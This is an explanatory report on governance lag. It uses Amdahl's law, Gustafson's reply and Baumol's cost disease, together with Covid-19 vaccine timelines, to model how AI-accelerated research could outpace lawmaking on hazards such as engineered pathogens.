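# Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease as models of uneven acceleration by AI

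## The claim that AI speeds research but not lawmaking

Amdahl's law, from computing, and Baumol's cost disease, from economics, both model systems in which some parts get faster while others do not. Amdahl's law calculates how much sooner a whole job finishes when only some of its steps speed up. Baumol's cost disease describes how much more expensive work becomes, relative to everything else, when its productivity stays flat while productivity elsewhere rises.

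Both models are decades older than today's artificial intelligence, but AI gives them a new use. Many people who study AI expect it to speed up scientific research a great deal, while lawmaking may continue at about its old pace because it depends on elections, hearings and bargaining between people. In this report, *uneven acceleration* means that some activities get much faster while others, on which people also depend, do not. The worry is that a dangerous technology, such as an AI system or a new way of making a pathogen, could arrive years before the rules to contain it.

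### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this claim at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, at the old rate, in less than ten. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort rises steeply.

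To illustrate that pace, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The time for decisions shrinks as well. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. This is one participant's recollection, but it bears directly on the thought experiment's subject, how choices change when people have less time to make them.

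MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological progress is a problem only if some processes, such as deliberation, don't speed up too. If everything sped up together, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. But speeding up technology is like slowing down every process that doesn't speed up with it. They illustrate this with a second scenario, in which the century from 1925 to 2025 keeps its normal length and all its technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

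The figure is a tenth of a waking day of sixteen hours and forty minutes. Over the whole century, people therefore get only the waking hours of one ordinary decade to deal with a century's worth of new weapons, medicines and crises. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that they would understand new developments less well, feel more pressure to act on them, and blunder more often.

The image of sleepy legislators captures the loss of thinking time better than the effect of fixed schedules. The United States still holds twenty-five presidential elections in the drowsy century, but only two in the compressed decade. Real acceleration would therefore be harder on institutions with fixed terms and sessions than the image suggests, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do list rigid institutional schedules as a separate drag.

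They think AI advisers might help government decision-makers a good deal, though human brains and institutional timetables would still limit the pace. They doubt that even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would necessarily do much to shorten the years it can take to negotiate new treaties and institutions. They do not argue that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

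They list engineered pathogens among the dangers. Rapid progress would make gene synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order) cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to make a weapon. They also stress that many of the coming problems are not "about" AI, just as most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. In their view, AI changes when such problems arrive and in what order.

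Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a more official version of the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts worked on. They write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is rules that assign duties to AI developers according to the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. This evidence is about regulating AI. The slowness of legislatures applies to other subjects too, but the evidence doesn't show how quickly a biological hazard would appear.

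### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The complaint that law trails technology is much older than the claim about AI. Scholars of law and policy call it the *pacing problem*. Academics at Arizona State University were among those who used the term, and the university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics paid for the first years of a "Pacing Project". The project led to a collection of essays, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011).

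In a chapter of that book, Marchant argued that computing power and the ability to read and write DNA had grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower over the same period. On this account, the gap would have widened even if technology had advanced at a steady pace.

Marchant also gave an example from American air-pollution law. Congress tied the deadlines and duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, and in the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically. Congress did not specify what would happen to the duties after a revision, and applying them unchanged would have been absurd. In this example, the pacing problem took the form of an old rule that no longer fit. With a wholly new hazard, the form to worry about is having no rule at all.

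Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally," a line repeated in the Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018). The line compares rates of growth, but knowing whether a particular hazard will arrive before a particular law requires a starting date and a duration for each.

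The Collingridge dilemma is relevant to the starting date for the law. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is young, but by the time they know what harm it does, it has become entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the dilemma as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. A technology's harmful effects usually become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their economic and social arrangements around it.

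Collingridge's dilemma is perhaps cited too readily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite it often but engage less deeply with Collingridge's work. Applying the dilemma to biology requires care, because Collingridge was thinking of technologies that whole industries come to rely on. Control over a method for making a dangerous pathogen is hard to recover even if no one relies on it, because the method cannot be withdrawn once it has spread.

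Bengio and colleagues have recently made much the same point about AI, calling it an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. When the UN (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July, it similarly warned that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence too late to use it. The two sources are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the UN panel.

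### The argument in four premises

Put together, these ideas make an argument that one can write out and check:

1. AI greatly speeds up the research that creates hazards.
2. Lawmaking stays at human speed.
3. Law is what contains the hazard.
4. Lawmaking starts only once people have recognised the hazard.

Therefore, as AI speeds up research, the time during which a hazard exists without effective rules against it gets longer.

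The first premise concerns only the research that leads to a given hazard, so it is narrower than the claim of a century's progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to speed up far more than others. They put mathematics, computer science and computational biology among the fast ones, ahead of fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. Research on a pathogen could involve both computation and laboratory work, so we can't infer how much it would speed up from an average for technology as a whole.

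The evidence so far for the second premise describes past and present legislatures, but the premise is about legislatures that would have the same AI as researchers. Marchant's finding that lawmaking slowed over recent decades supports the complaint that it is slow, but it also means that the pace of lawmaking is not fixed.

The argument also depends on a third premise, often unstated, that *new* law must contain the hazard. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) comes close to rejecting it. Dickinson holds that the general law of injury, contract and crime already covers most of what new technologies do, and that special statutes tend to entrench established firms and go out of date. Where that is right, the rules are in force before the hazard exists and there is no gap to measure. Dickinson's cases run from the printing press and the elevator to chatbots that defame people, and a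 court can order compensation for many such harms afterwards. A court can repair much less of the harm from an epidemic, although *Law Proofing the Future* does count biotechnology among the fields to which Dickinson's argument applies. Some protections also require no prohibition. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, both of which would reduce the harm from a pathogen whether or not a legislature had acted against its makers.

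The fourth premise is Collingridge's point about knowledge, restated as a rule of timing. It describes a habit that some of the writers who describe it want to break. In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland argued against the policy of leaving new science mostly alone until it nears application. He thought lawmakers learn a technology more easily if they follow it from its early stages, and that they may still be able to influence its design before other systems come to depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want work on certain institutions and treaties to begin years before anyone needs them. This advice makes sense only if people can change the habit that premise 4 describes.

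### A running example

To test the argument, suppose that scientists working at the pace of research before AI would need 10 years to develop a usable biological hazard, and that lawmakers need 5 years to produce rules against it. AI then speeds up the research tenfold, and we assume at first that it speeds up every part equally. The figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real pathogen. The factor of ten matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade.

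The *speedup factor*, *s*, is how many times faster an activity runs than before. Here *s* = 10, so the 10 years of research take 10/*s* = 1 year.

*Governance latency*, written *L*, is the time from the start of lawmaking on a hazard to rules that take effect. Here *L* = 5 years. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, proposes a test for when a government has responded. A change in an enforceable obligation or the opening of a formal regulatory review counts, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. *L* uses a stricter test and ends only when binding rules are in force, because a review that has only just opened restrains nobody. Liu also separates the time institutions take to see a change from the time they take to respond once they have verified it. *L* includes only the second,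 so it leaves out any years in which nobody notices the hazard.

The *hazard–governance gap* is the time from when the hazard becomes usable to when effective rules against it exist, or zero if the rules come first. It depends on both durations and on when lawmakers begin. If they began on the first day of research, their rules would be ready five years before the hazard at the old pace and four years after it at the new one. Premise 4 excludes such an early start, so the gap also depends on how far the research has gone when people recognise the hazard, which is a separate quantity from *s* and *L*.

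## Amdahl's law: how one slow stage limits total time

In the running example, we use Amdahl's law only to calculate how much sooner people finish both the research and the lawmaking if AI speeds up the research tenfold and lawmaking takes as long as ever.

### From parallel computers to a formula

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that housekeeping, the instructions computers spend on managing data, limits how much faster extra processors can make a computer. He was responding to predictions, made for over a decade, that single computers were reaching their limits and that real progress would come from connecting many of them to work on one problem. Housekeeping had made up about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs for some ten years, and it appeared to be sequential, so that extra processors could not share it. On a machine built for a single purpose,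 engineers might halve the housekeeping, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that they could cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit such a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however fast the rest became.

The paper has no equations and only one figure, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remarked, but the algebra is short. Suppose a job takes time *T*, and let the *accelerable share*, *p*, be the fraction of that time that the new technology can speed up. The accelerable part takes *pT* and the rest takes (1 − *p*)*T*. If the accelerable part now runs *s* times faster, it takes *pT*/*s*, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speedup, *S*, is the old time divided by the new time, and *T* cancels:

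*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), the *Amdahl ceiling*. If housekeeping takes 40 per cent of the original time, *p* is 0.6 and the ceiling is 2.5. Cutting housekeeping to 20 per cent of the original time raises the ceiling to 5, the bottom of Amdahl's range.

The slow part's share of the new total is (1 − *p*)/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which equals (1 − *p*) × *S*. A job that now runs twice as fast therefore spends twice as large a share of its time on the slow part.

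The derivation doesn't depend on computers, or on why the fast part became fast. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies Amdahl's law to chip design, supposing that engineers spend a fifth of a project's time writing candidate designs and the rest checking and reviewing them. An AI that writes designs 20 times faster would then speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one would speed it up by 1.25.

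The formula gives an upper limit on speedup, and real teams can fall short of it. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed teams of one to five AI agents on sets of twenty programming tasks. Larger teams finished sooner when eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent of one another, but extra agents brought almost no gain when sixteen were interdependent. Even on the mostly independent sets, the teams were slower overall than the formula allows, though two of the three models accounted for most of the shortfall. The formula leaves out the overhead of dividing up work and the delay when one worker finishes late.

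### The running example in strict sequence

The research and the lawmaking can be treated as one job that ends when the rules take effect. If lawmakers start only when the scientists have finished, the job takes 10 + 5 = 15 years at the old pace. Research takes up 10 of those years, so *p* = 2/3 and the Amdahl ceiling is 3.

| Research speedup (*s*) | Research (years) | Lawmaking (years) | Total (years) | Overall speedup (*S*) | Lawmaking's share of total |
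|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 | 2.94 | 98% |
| no limit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 100% |

The first tenfold speedup saves nine years. Another saves only 0.9 years, because only one year of research remains. At that point, cutting the lawmakers' five years to four would save more time than making the scientists ten times faster again. Amdahl similarly thought that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

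The tenfold figure is generous if it covers every part of the research. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies Amdahl's law to science and lists steps that AI currently barely shortens: legal agreements between universities, approvals for protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review. Some of these take years. How far AI speeds up hazardous research is a separate question, but any such delay would lower *p*.

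### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Moderna vaccine is a real case with public dates. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and researchers from the US government finalized the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, according to a company press release in Pharma's Almanac (2020). (The press release dates the sharing of the viral sequence to 11 January, which would change the counts here by one day.) Moderna completed the first batch on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

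The phase 3 trial, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, began on 27 July. NIAID, the US infectious-disease institute that helped develop the vaccine, announced it that day in *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, and Moderna's chief executive announced this the same day in *Moderna's mRNA Vaccine Against COVID-19 Receives FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (Bancel, 2020).

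The vaccine was authorised 343 days after the viral sequence was released. Design took three of those days, less than 1 per cent, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days. Speeding up design alone could have made the whole process at most about 1.01 times as fast. The 277 days from the first human dose to authorisation were 81 per cent of the total, and halving them would have saved more than four months.

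The designers could work in days because scientists had already learned, on related coronaviruses, how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best provokes an immune response. If the total includes that earlier work, research takes up far more of it, so the short design time doesn't show that research speed mattered little. The value of *p* always depends on when one says the job begins. The running example has the same weakness, since someone had to choose the first day of its ten years of research.

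Ordinary drugs show a milder version of the pattern. In a report on AI and the life sciences, OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, out of 12 to 15 years from research to approval. If every other step took no time, the whole path would be only about 1.4 to 1.8 times faster.

### Gustafson's reply: a bigger job in the same time

All these calculations assume that people use the extra speed to finish the same job sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a faster computer that way, except in academic studies of computers. A group at Sandia National Laboratories, where Gustafson worked, had run three engineering programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential part of these programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. For those shares, Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported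 1,016 to 1,021.

The difference came from the size of the job. Engineers with a bigger machine simulate a beam or a wave in finer detail and let the program run for about as long as before. The calculation that the processors share grows with the machine, but the sequential steps, such as loading the program, do not. So Gustafson held the running time constant and asked how long the old machine would have needed for the *new*, bigger job. If *p*′ is the accelerated part's share of the time on the fast machine, the answer is

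scaled speedup = (1 − *p*′) + *p*′ × *s*

which has no ceiling.

The two formulas are consistent. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) rewrites Gustafson's formula as Amdahl's, with the share of work that can be accelerated rising as the machine grows. In the running example, suppose the whole job still takes 15 years, with 10 years of research and 5 of lawmaking. At tenfold speed, the scientists do research that would once have taken 100 years. This larger job would have taken 105 years at the old pace. The scaled speedup is therefore 105/15 = 7, above Amdahl's ceiling of 3, even though the rules still take effect in year 15.

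For a legislature, Gustafson's reply would mean getting more done in the same five years. If its staff used AI to read the evidence and compare drafts, they might write a law for a whole family of pathogens in the time they once needed for one. Such a law might also go out of date more slowly, but it would not arrive any earlier, which is a serious limitation if the problem is that the hazard arrives before the law.

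Even this gain depends on the slow part staying the same size while the job grows. Loading a program takes the same time however large the job is, but bargaining over a law may take longer when the bill covers ten times as many laboratories, because many more people have a reason to object. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models people working with AI and assumes, unlike Gustafson, that the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows in proportion to the task. If lawmaking grew the same way, so that ten times as much research needed ten laws, passed one after another and taking five years each, the speedup would fall back to 2.5. Neither source establishes how a legislature's work grows, since Liang assumes proportional growth without measuring it and Gustafson's measurements are of computer programs.

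### Overlapping stages and the critical path

The strict sequence is also an assumption, and companies deliberately departed from it in the vaccine programme. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that vaccine developers usually work through their stages mostly one after another. Two of the companies said they do this partly to limit financial risk, because each stage is expensive and its results help them judge whether the next is likely to succeed. During the pandemic, companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, did some animal studies alongside human trials, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government took on part of the financial risk.

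When stages overlap, adding up their durations overstates the total time. The total depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Shortening a step brings the finish forward only if the step is on this path, and only until another chain becomes the longest. In Wang's example, a faster design tool saves no time because its output was already waiting for a mandatory review.

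Some steps in the vaccine programme could not overlap. Every company still collected early safety and antibody data from a small number of people before starting its large trials. The analyses behind the first two authorisations also included about two months of monitoring participants for harmful effects after vaccination, a period that more money or faster analysis could not shorten.

The total in the running example changes if part of the lawmaking can overlap with the research. Suppose two of the five years go to hearings and drafting, which lawmakers could do during the research, and the other three go to negotiations and votes, which need the finished research. At the old pace, hearings and drafting fit inside the ten years of research, so the total is 10 + 3 = 13 years. With research ten times faster, the research takes one year, but hearings and drafting still take two. The longest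 chain is now hearings and drafting followed by negotiations and votes, so the total is 2 + 3 = 5 years.

A further tenfold research speedup then saves no time, compared with 0.9 years if the stages ran one after the other, because research is no longer on the critical path. The overlap saves one year, but only if lawmakers start before the hazard is fully developed, and the argument's fourth premise is that they do not.

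### A slow stage that gets faster, or slower

Amdahl's formula also treats the slow part as fixed, but slow parts do change. According to OpenAI, the FDA's time to review a new drug has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Over part of the same period, the clinical trials that precede review became longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. The official review sped up while the scientific testing slowed down, which counts against the assumption that institutions are always the part that cannot improve.

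In the running example, if lawmaking shortened in the same proportion as FDA review, it would take about 1.9 years instead of five. With research at one year, the total would be about 2.9 years and the overall speedup about 5.2, which exceeds the ceiling of 3 because that ceiling assumes lawmaking takes five years. If lawmaking instead lengthened in the same proportion as clinical trials did, the total would rise from 6 years to about 6.4. Drug review and legislation are different processes, so these figures show only how sensitive the total has become to the length of its slow stage.

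People can also target the slow stage. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants vaccines ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of a new pandemic threat being recognised. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* puts the comparable figure for the first Covid-19 vaccines at 326 days. In January 2026, the French research agency ANRS summarised the latest progress review in *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission*. The review found that 100 days is not yet achievable in many areas.

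Amdahl acknowledged that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but added, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." AI may be unusually good at removing some of them. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) considers whether checking and choosing would hold science back if machine reasoning were cheap and plentiful. One objection is that both involve reasoning, so they should get cheaper too. DeBardeleben answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made, or authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

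On that view, the five years of lawmaking include both analysis, which AI could shorten, and the work of authorised people reaching a decision that others will accept. Only the second belongs in the fixed part of the formula, and nobody has yet shown how much of the five years it would take up. The formula also assumes that extra research cannot substitute for missing rules, although a good enough vaccine or air filter sometimes might.

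### Jobs that need their last stage

Even if all its assumptions hold, Amdahl's law limits only the time to finish a *whole* job. The law suits vaccine development because a company may not distribute a vaccine until a regulator authorises it. People benefit only at the end, so a slow last stage delays the benefit of all the earlier work.

The Covid-19 virus could spread without authorisation, and CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) reports more than 70 million recorded cases and 1.6 million deaths before the first vaccine received emergency authorisation. Similarly, in the running example, the rules take effect after six years, a speedup of 2.5, but the hazard is usable after one year, ten times sooner than before, because it does not have to wait for the remaining five years of lawmaking.

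## Baumol's cost disease: why slow work takes a growing share of cost

In the running example, AI makes research ten times faster. If each researcher also produces ten times as much for the same pay, research becomes cheaper, and lawmaking becomes more expensive by comparison even though lawmaking hasn't changed. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this effect, now called the *cost disease*, in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966).

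### Why musicians' pay rises

The best-known example is a string quartet. As Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains, a live performance of a Beethoven quartet needs as many musicians and as much time as it did centuries ago, yet musicians now earn more than they did then. If they didn't, they would leave for other jobs. A factory can cover higher wages by making more goods per worker, but a quartet can't raise its output this way, so each concert costs more.

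Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, argued that productivity grows in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others because labour plays a different role in each. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, people pay for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and critics and audiences would be concerned by any attempt to reduce it. Baumol thought the difference was one of degree, because jet aircraft had cut the time a professor needs to travel across the country and give a lecture, and broadcasting offered a close substitute for live concerts.

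### The two-sector model

Baumol's 1967 model has two sectors, which employ only labour and pay the same wage, *w*. In the slow sector, each worker always makes *a* units a year. In the fast sector, each worker makes *b* units a year at first, and that output grows at a constant rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *be*^*rt*, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. The cost of a unit is the wage divided by output per worker:

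slow sector: *w*/*a*

fast sector: *w*/(*be*^*rt*)

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative cost of the slow product:

relative cost = (*b*/*a*) × *e*^*rt*

If both sectors pay the same wage, the wage cancels, so the relative cost rises at the rate *r* whatever happens to wages. If productivity in the slow sector also grows, at a lower rate *q*, the relative cost rises at *r* − *q*. When *r* − *q* is 2 per cent a year, the relative cost doubles in about 35 years.

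Wages determine which price people see change. Baumol assumed that wages rise as fast as productivity in the fast sector. The money price of the fast sector's product then stays the same, while the slow sector's product gets more expensive. If wages did not rise, the slow sector's product would keep its old price and the fast sector's would get cheaper.

The model's prediction for employment and growth needs a further assumption, that people go on consuming the two products in the same proportions. As each fast-sector worker produces more, it takes more slow-sector workers to keep up. If there are *K* slow-sector workers for every fast-sector worker at the start, there are *Ke*^*rt* after *t* years. The slow sector's share of all workers is therefore *Ke*^*rt*/(1 + *Ke*^*rt*), which approaches one. Total output grows at *r* multiplied by the share of workers still in the fast sector:

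overall growth = *r* / (1 + *Ke*^*rt*)

Suppose that workers are evenly divided between the two sectors at first and *r* is 2 per cent. Overall growth starts at 1 per cent a year. After about 115 years, productivity in the fast sector has risen tenfold, ten workers in eleven are in the slow sector, and growth has fallen below 0.2 per cent. Growth keeps falling towards zero, or towards *q* if the slow sector improves at that rate. In the running example, AI brings a rise of the same size, tenfold, to research.

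### Demand for the slow service

People may not keep buying as much of a service whose price keeps rising. Baumol showed that if they divide their spending between the two products in constant proportions, output of the slow product shrinks towards zero relative to output of the fast one, and no workers need to move between sectors.

Baumol found examples of both outcomes. American families paid rising college fees because so many attractive jobs required a degree. Stately houses, which take a lot of labour to run, had almost disappeared, and theatres were raising their prices while their audiences dwindled. Amateurs took over some slow work, though he considered them a highly imperfect substitute for professionals. The relative cost rises in all these cases, but the slow service takes a growing share of spending only if people keep buying nearly as much of it.

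Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these predictions using US industry accounts from 1948 to 2001. In industries where productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly, prices rose almost one percentage point a year faster and output grew about three-quarters of a point a year more slowly.

These figures put American industry between Baumol's two cases. Slower productivity growth would have made no difference to output if the mix of products had stayed fixed, and would have made output lag by a full point if spending shares had stayed fixed. In fact, the slower industry's prices rose about a point a year faster and its output grew three-quarters of a point slower, so spending on its product grew roughly a quarter of a point a year faster. Slow work took a growing share of spending, even though people bought relatively less of it as its relative price rose.

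In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (1995), Baumol compared health spending per person in six rich countries between 1960 and 1991. Inflation-adjusted spending did not fall over any decade in any of the six, though their health systems differ greatly. Baumol concluded that the cause was more fundamental than any one country's institutions. But spending per person also rises when people get more or better treatment, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the cost disease than Nordhaus's price data.

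The evidence is thinnest for government, because economists can rarely measure what it produces. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023), a review of the debate, notes that counting the cases an agency processes doesn't measure how well it handles them, which usually matters more. The review adds that a constant percentage error does not distort a growth rate. Growth estimates can therefore be accurate if statisticians understate the quality of public services by the same proportion each year, but not if laws gradually get better or worse and the statistics miss the change.

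### Products with a fast part and a slow part

Many products combine both kinds of work. Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff examined such products in 1985, and Baumol reported some of their results in *Information Technology and the Service Sector*. Their example was computing. The price of hardware fell steeply in the 1970s, but people still had to write the software and maintain the machines. On some estimates, the share of computing budgets spent on this work rose from perhaps 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within the decade.

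Buyers therefore spent four times as much on hardware as on handicraft at the start, and only a quarter as much by the end. If the mix of the two had stayed the same, hardware would have had to become 16 times cheaper relative to labour to produce this shift. Once handicraft makes up 80 per cent of the budget, even free hardware would cut the total by only a fifth, so the cost of computing mostly follows the pay of programmers.

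Baumol and his colleagues also found that services had employed a growing share of American workers without producing a growing share of output. The number of graduates, concerts and tons of rubbish collected had, if anything, fallen slightly relative to the number of watches, shoes and shovels.

The computing figures are rough, and the example is dated. Baumol counted writing software among the handicrafts, but AI agents now do programming tasks, including the ones that Mieczkowski and colleagues timed. In 1967 he had argued that an activity belongs to the slow sector because of its technological structure, not by historical accident, but the change in software suggests that this structure can change. The chapter that calls software a handicraft also lists "certain types of research" as handicrafts, so the claim that AI will greatly speed up research already assumes that some work has moved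 from Baumol's slow sector to the fast one.

### Slow work that supplies fast work

Baumol's forecast for growth is less secure than his forecast for relative cost. Oulton's *Must the growth rate decline?* (Bank of England working paper, 1999; journal version, 2001) showed that the growth forecast holds only if the slow sector sells its output to consumers.

Oulton compared two imaginary economies. One produces cars and haircuts, both for consumers. Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year in car-making and 0.5 per cent in hairdressing. If the share of workers who cut hair rises from 20 to 40 per cent, overall productivity growth falls from 1.7 to 1.4 per cent, because it is the average of the two rates, weighted by each industry's share of workers.

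The other economy makes cars, which consumers buy, and business services such as accounting, which only car makers buy. Better car-making raises car output by the full 2 per cent, and better business services add to that in proportion to their share of the work. If workers move into business services, the slower-improving sector, and raise its share from 20 to 40 per cent, growth rises from 2.1 to 2.2 per cent.

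Baumol accepted this as a result he had overlooked. It matters because in the United States, Britain and France, finance and business services grew from about 3 or 4 per cent of hours worked in 1950 to about 13 per cent by 1996. But Oulton's result holds only if productivity in those services is rising, however slowly. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* reports that Jochen Hartwig and Hagen Krämer checked this in 2019 for six large economies and found that measured productivity in business services was falling. Oulton suspects errors in the data, and his corrections turn the falls into rises. Hartwig and Krämer accept his logic but disagree with him about the data.

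Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi make a milder forecast than Baumol's. In their model, the stagnant industries never take over the economy, and future slowdowns in productivity growth are no larger than past ones.

Some rules are also inputs to production. A company needs authorisation to sell a vaccine, much as a car maker needs accounting. To the extent that rules are inputs, the governing sector can grow without reducing economic growth, though governing would still become more expensive relative to research.

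### Whether a richer society can afford it

In the 1995 lecture, Baumol argued that rising health costs are a much less serious problem for society than they appear. The economist Joan Robinson had written to him that if productivity is rising everywhere, however unevenly, then the real cost of every product, the human labour it takes, is falling. In an article for *Policy Options* based on his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, he concluded that society can always afford the slow services. Even if a service takes as much labour as before, people can keep buying the same amount of it and still have more of everything else.

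His example was health care, which at recent rates of increase would grow from 15 per cent of the average person's income in 2005 to 62 per cent in 2105. That would leave 38 per cent for everything else, down from 85. But if real incomes grew 2.24-fold over the century, or about 0.8 per cent a year, 38 per cent of the new income would buy as much as 85 per cent of the old. With any faster growth, people would have more health care and more of other things.

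The arithmetic is sound for society as a whole, but *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* points out that where incomes grow unequally, poorer people may become unable to afford the slow services, as Baumol himself acknowledged. He also saw a danger that voters and governments might refuse to pay for services they could afford, because the rising price makes them believe they can't.

### Dearer deliberation

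Baumol wrote the 1967 paper to explain why American cities were short of money, and he put schools, police, hospitals and inspection services in the slow sector. On his account, a city's costs would rise even if it provided no more services than before and wasted no money.

Baumol did not discuss legislatures, but parts of their work fit his description. When a committee hears from the people a bill would affect, hearing them is part of the purpose, just as the playing is in a quintet. Summarising the evidence they submit is more like making an air conditioner, since nobody minds if it takes fewer hours.

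Suppose that all of lawmaking is slow, and that five years of it cost as much as five years of research. If research productivity then rises tenfold, the money for those five years of lawmaking could instead pay for research that once took 50 years. Legislators who compare the two may decide to spend less on deliberation by holding fewer hearings, employing fewer expert staff or taking less time to look for mistakes in a draft.

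The evidence for this temptation comes from other public services. In the foreword to Baumol's 1995 lecture, Adrian Towse of the Office of Health Economics summarised Baumol's view that publicly funded health care risks arbitrary cuts as politicians try to keep taxes down. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* extends the argument to AI: rising productivity in other sectors pushes up public-sector pay, and governments must choose between higher taxes, reduced services and unsustainable deficits. The pressure may be weaker for lawmaking, because a legislature costs far less than a health service and a government could pay much more for drafting and hearings without a noticeable tax rise.

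Baumol saw a greater danger in the products that get cheaper. In the *Policy Options* article, he argued that some of the gravest threats to humanity come from falling costs in the fast sector, such as those of weapons of all kinds. Cheaper gene synthesis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect from rapid progress, would be another example, because more people could then afford to make a pathogen, regardless of the price of deliberation.

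The cost disease lengthens governance latency only if a legislature responds to rising pay by cutting staff and the remaining staff need more time. Suppose that 20 people work on a law for five years, and their pay doubles. If the legislature doubles its budget, it can keep all 20 and finish in the same time. If its budget stays the same, it can employ only ten, who could spread the work over ten years or do half of it in five. Even if the work took longer, the dates of elections and sessions would stay the same.

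### When AI replaces researchers

In Baumol's account, musicians' pay rises because other employers compete for them. Something similar could happen to legislative staff if AI makes human researchers more valuable. A biologist who advises a committee could then earn more in a laboratory, and the legislature would have to match the offer. But if AI replaces researchers, laboratories would stop competing for biologists, and some of those who lose their jobs may look for work in government. Legislative staff pay could then stagnate or fall, and lawmaking would not necessarily cost more money than before.

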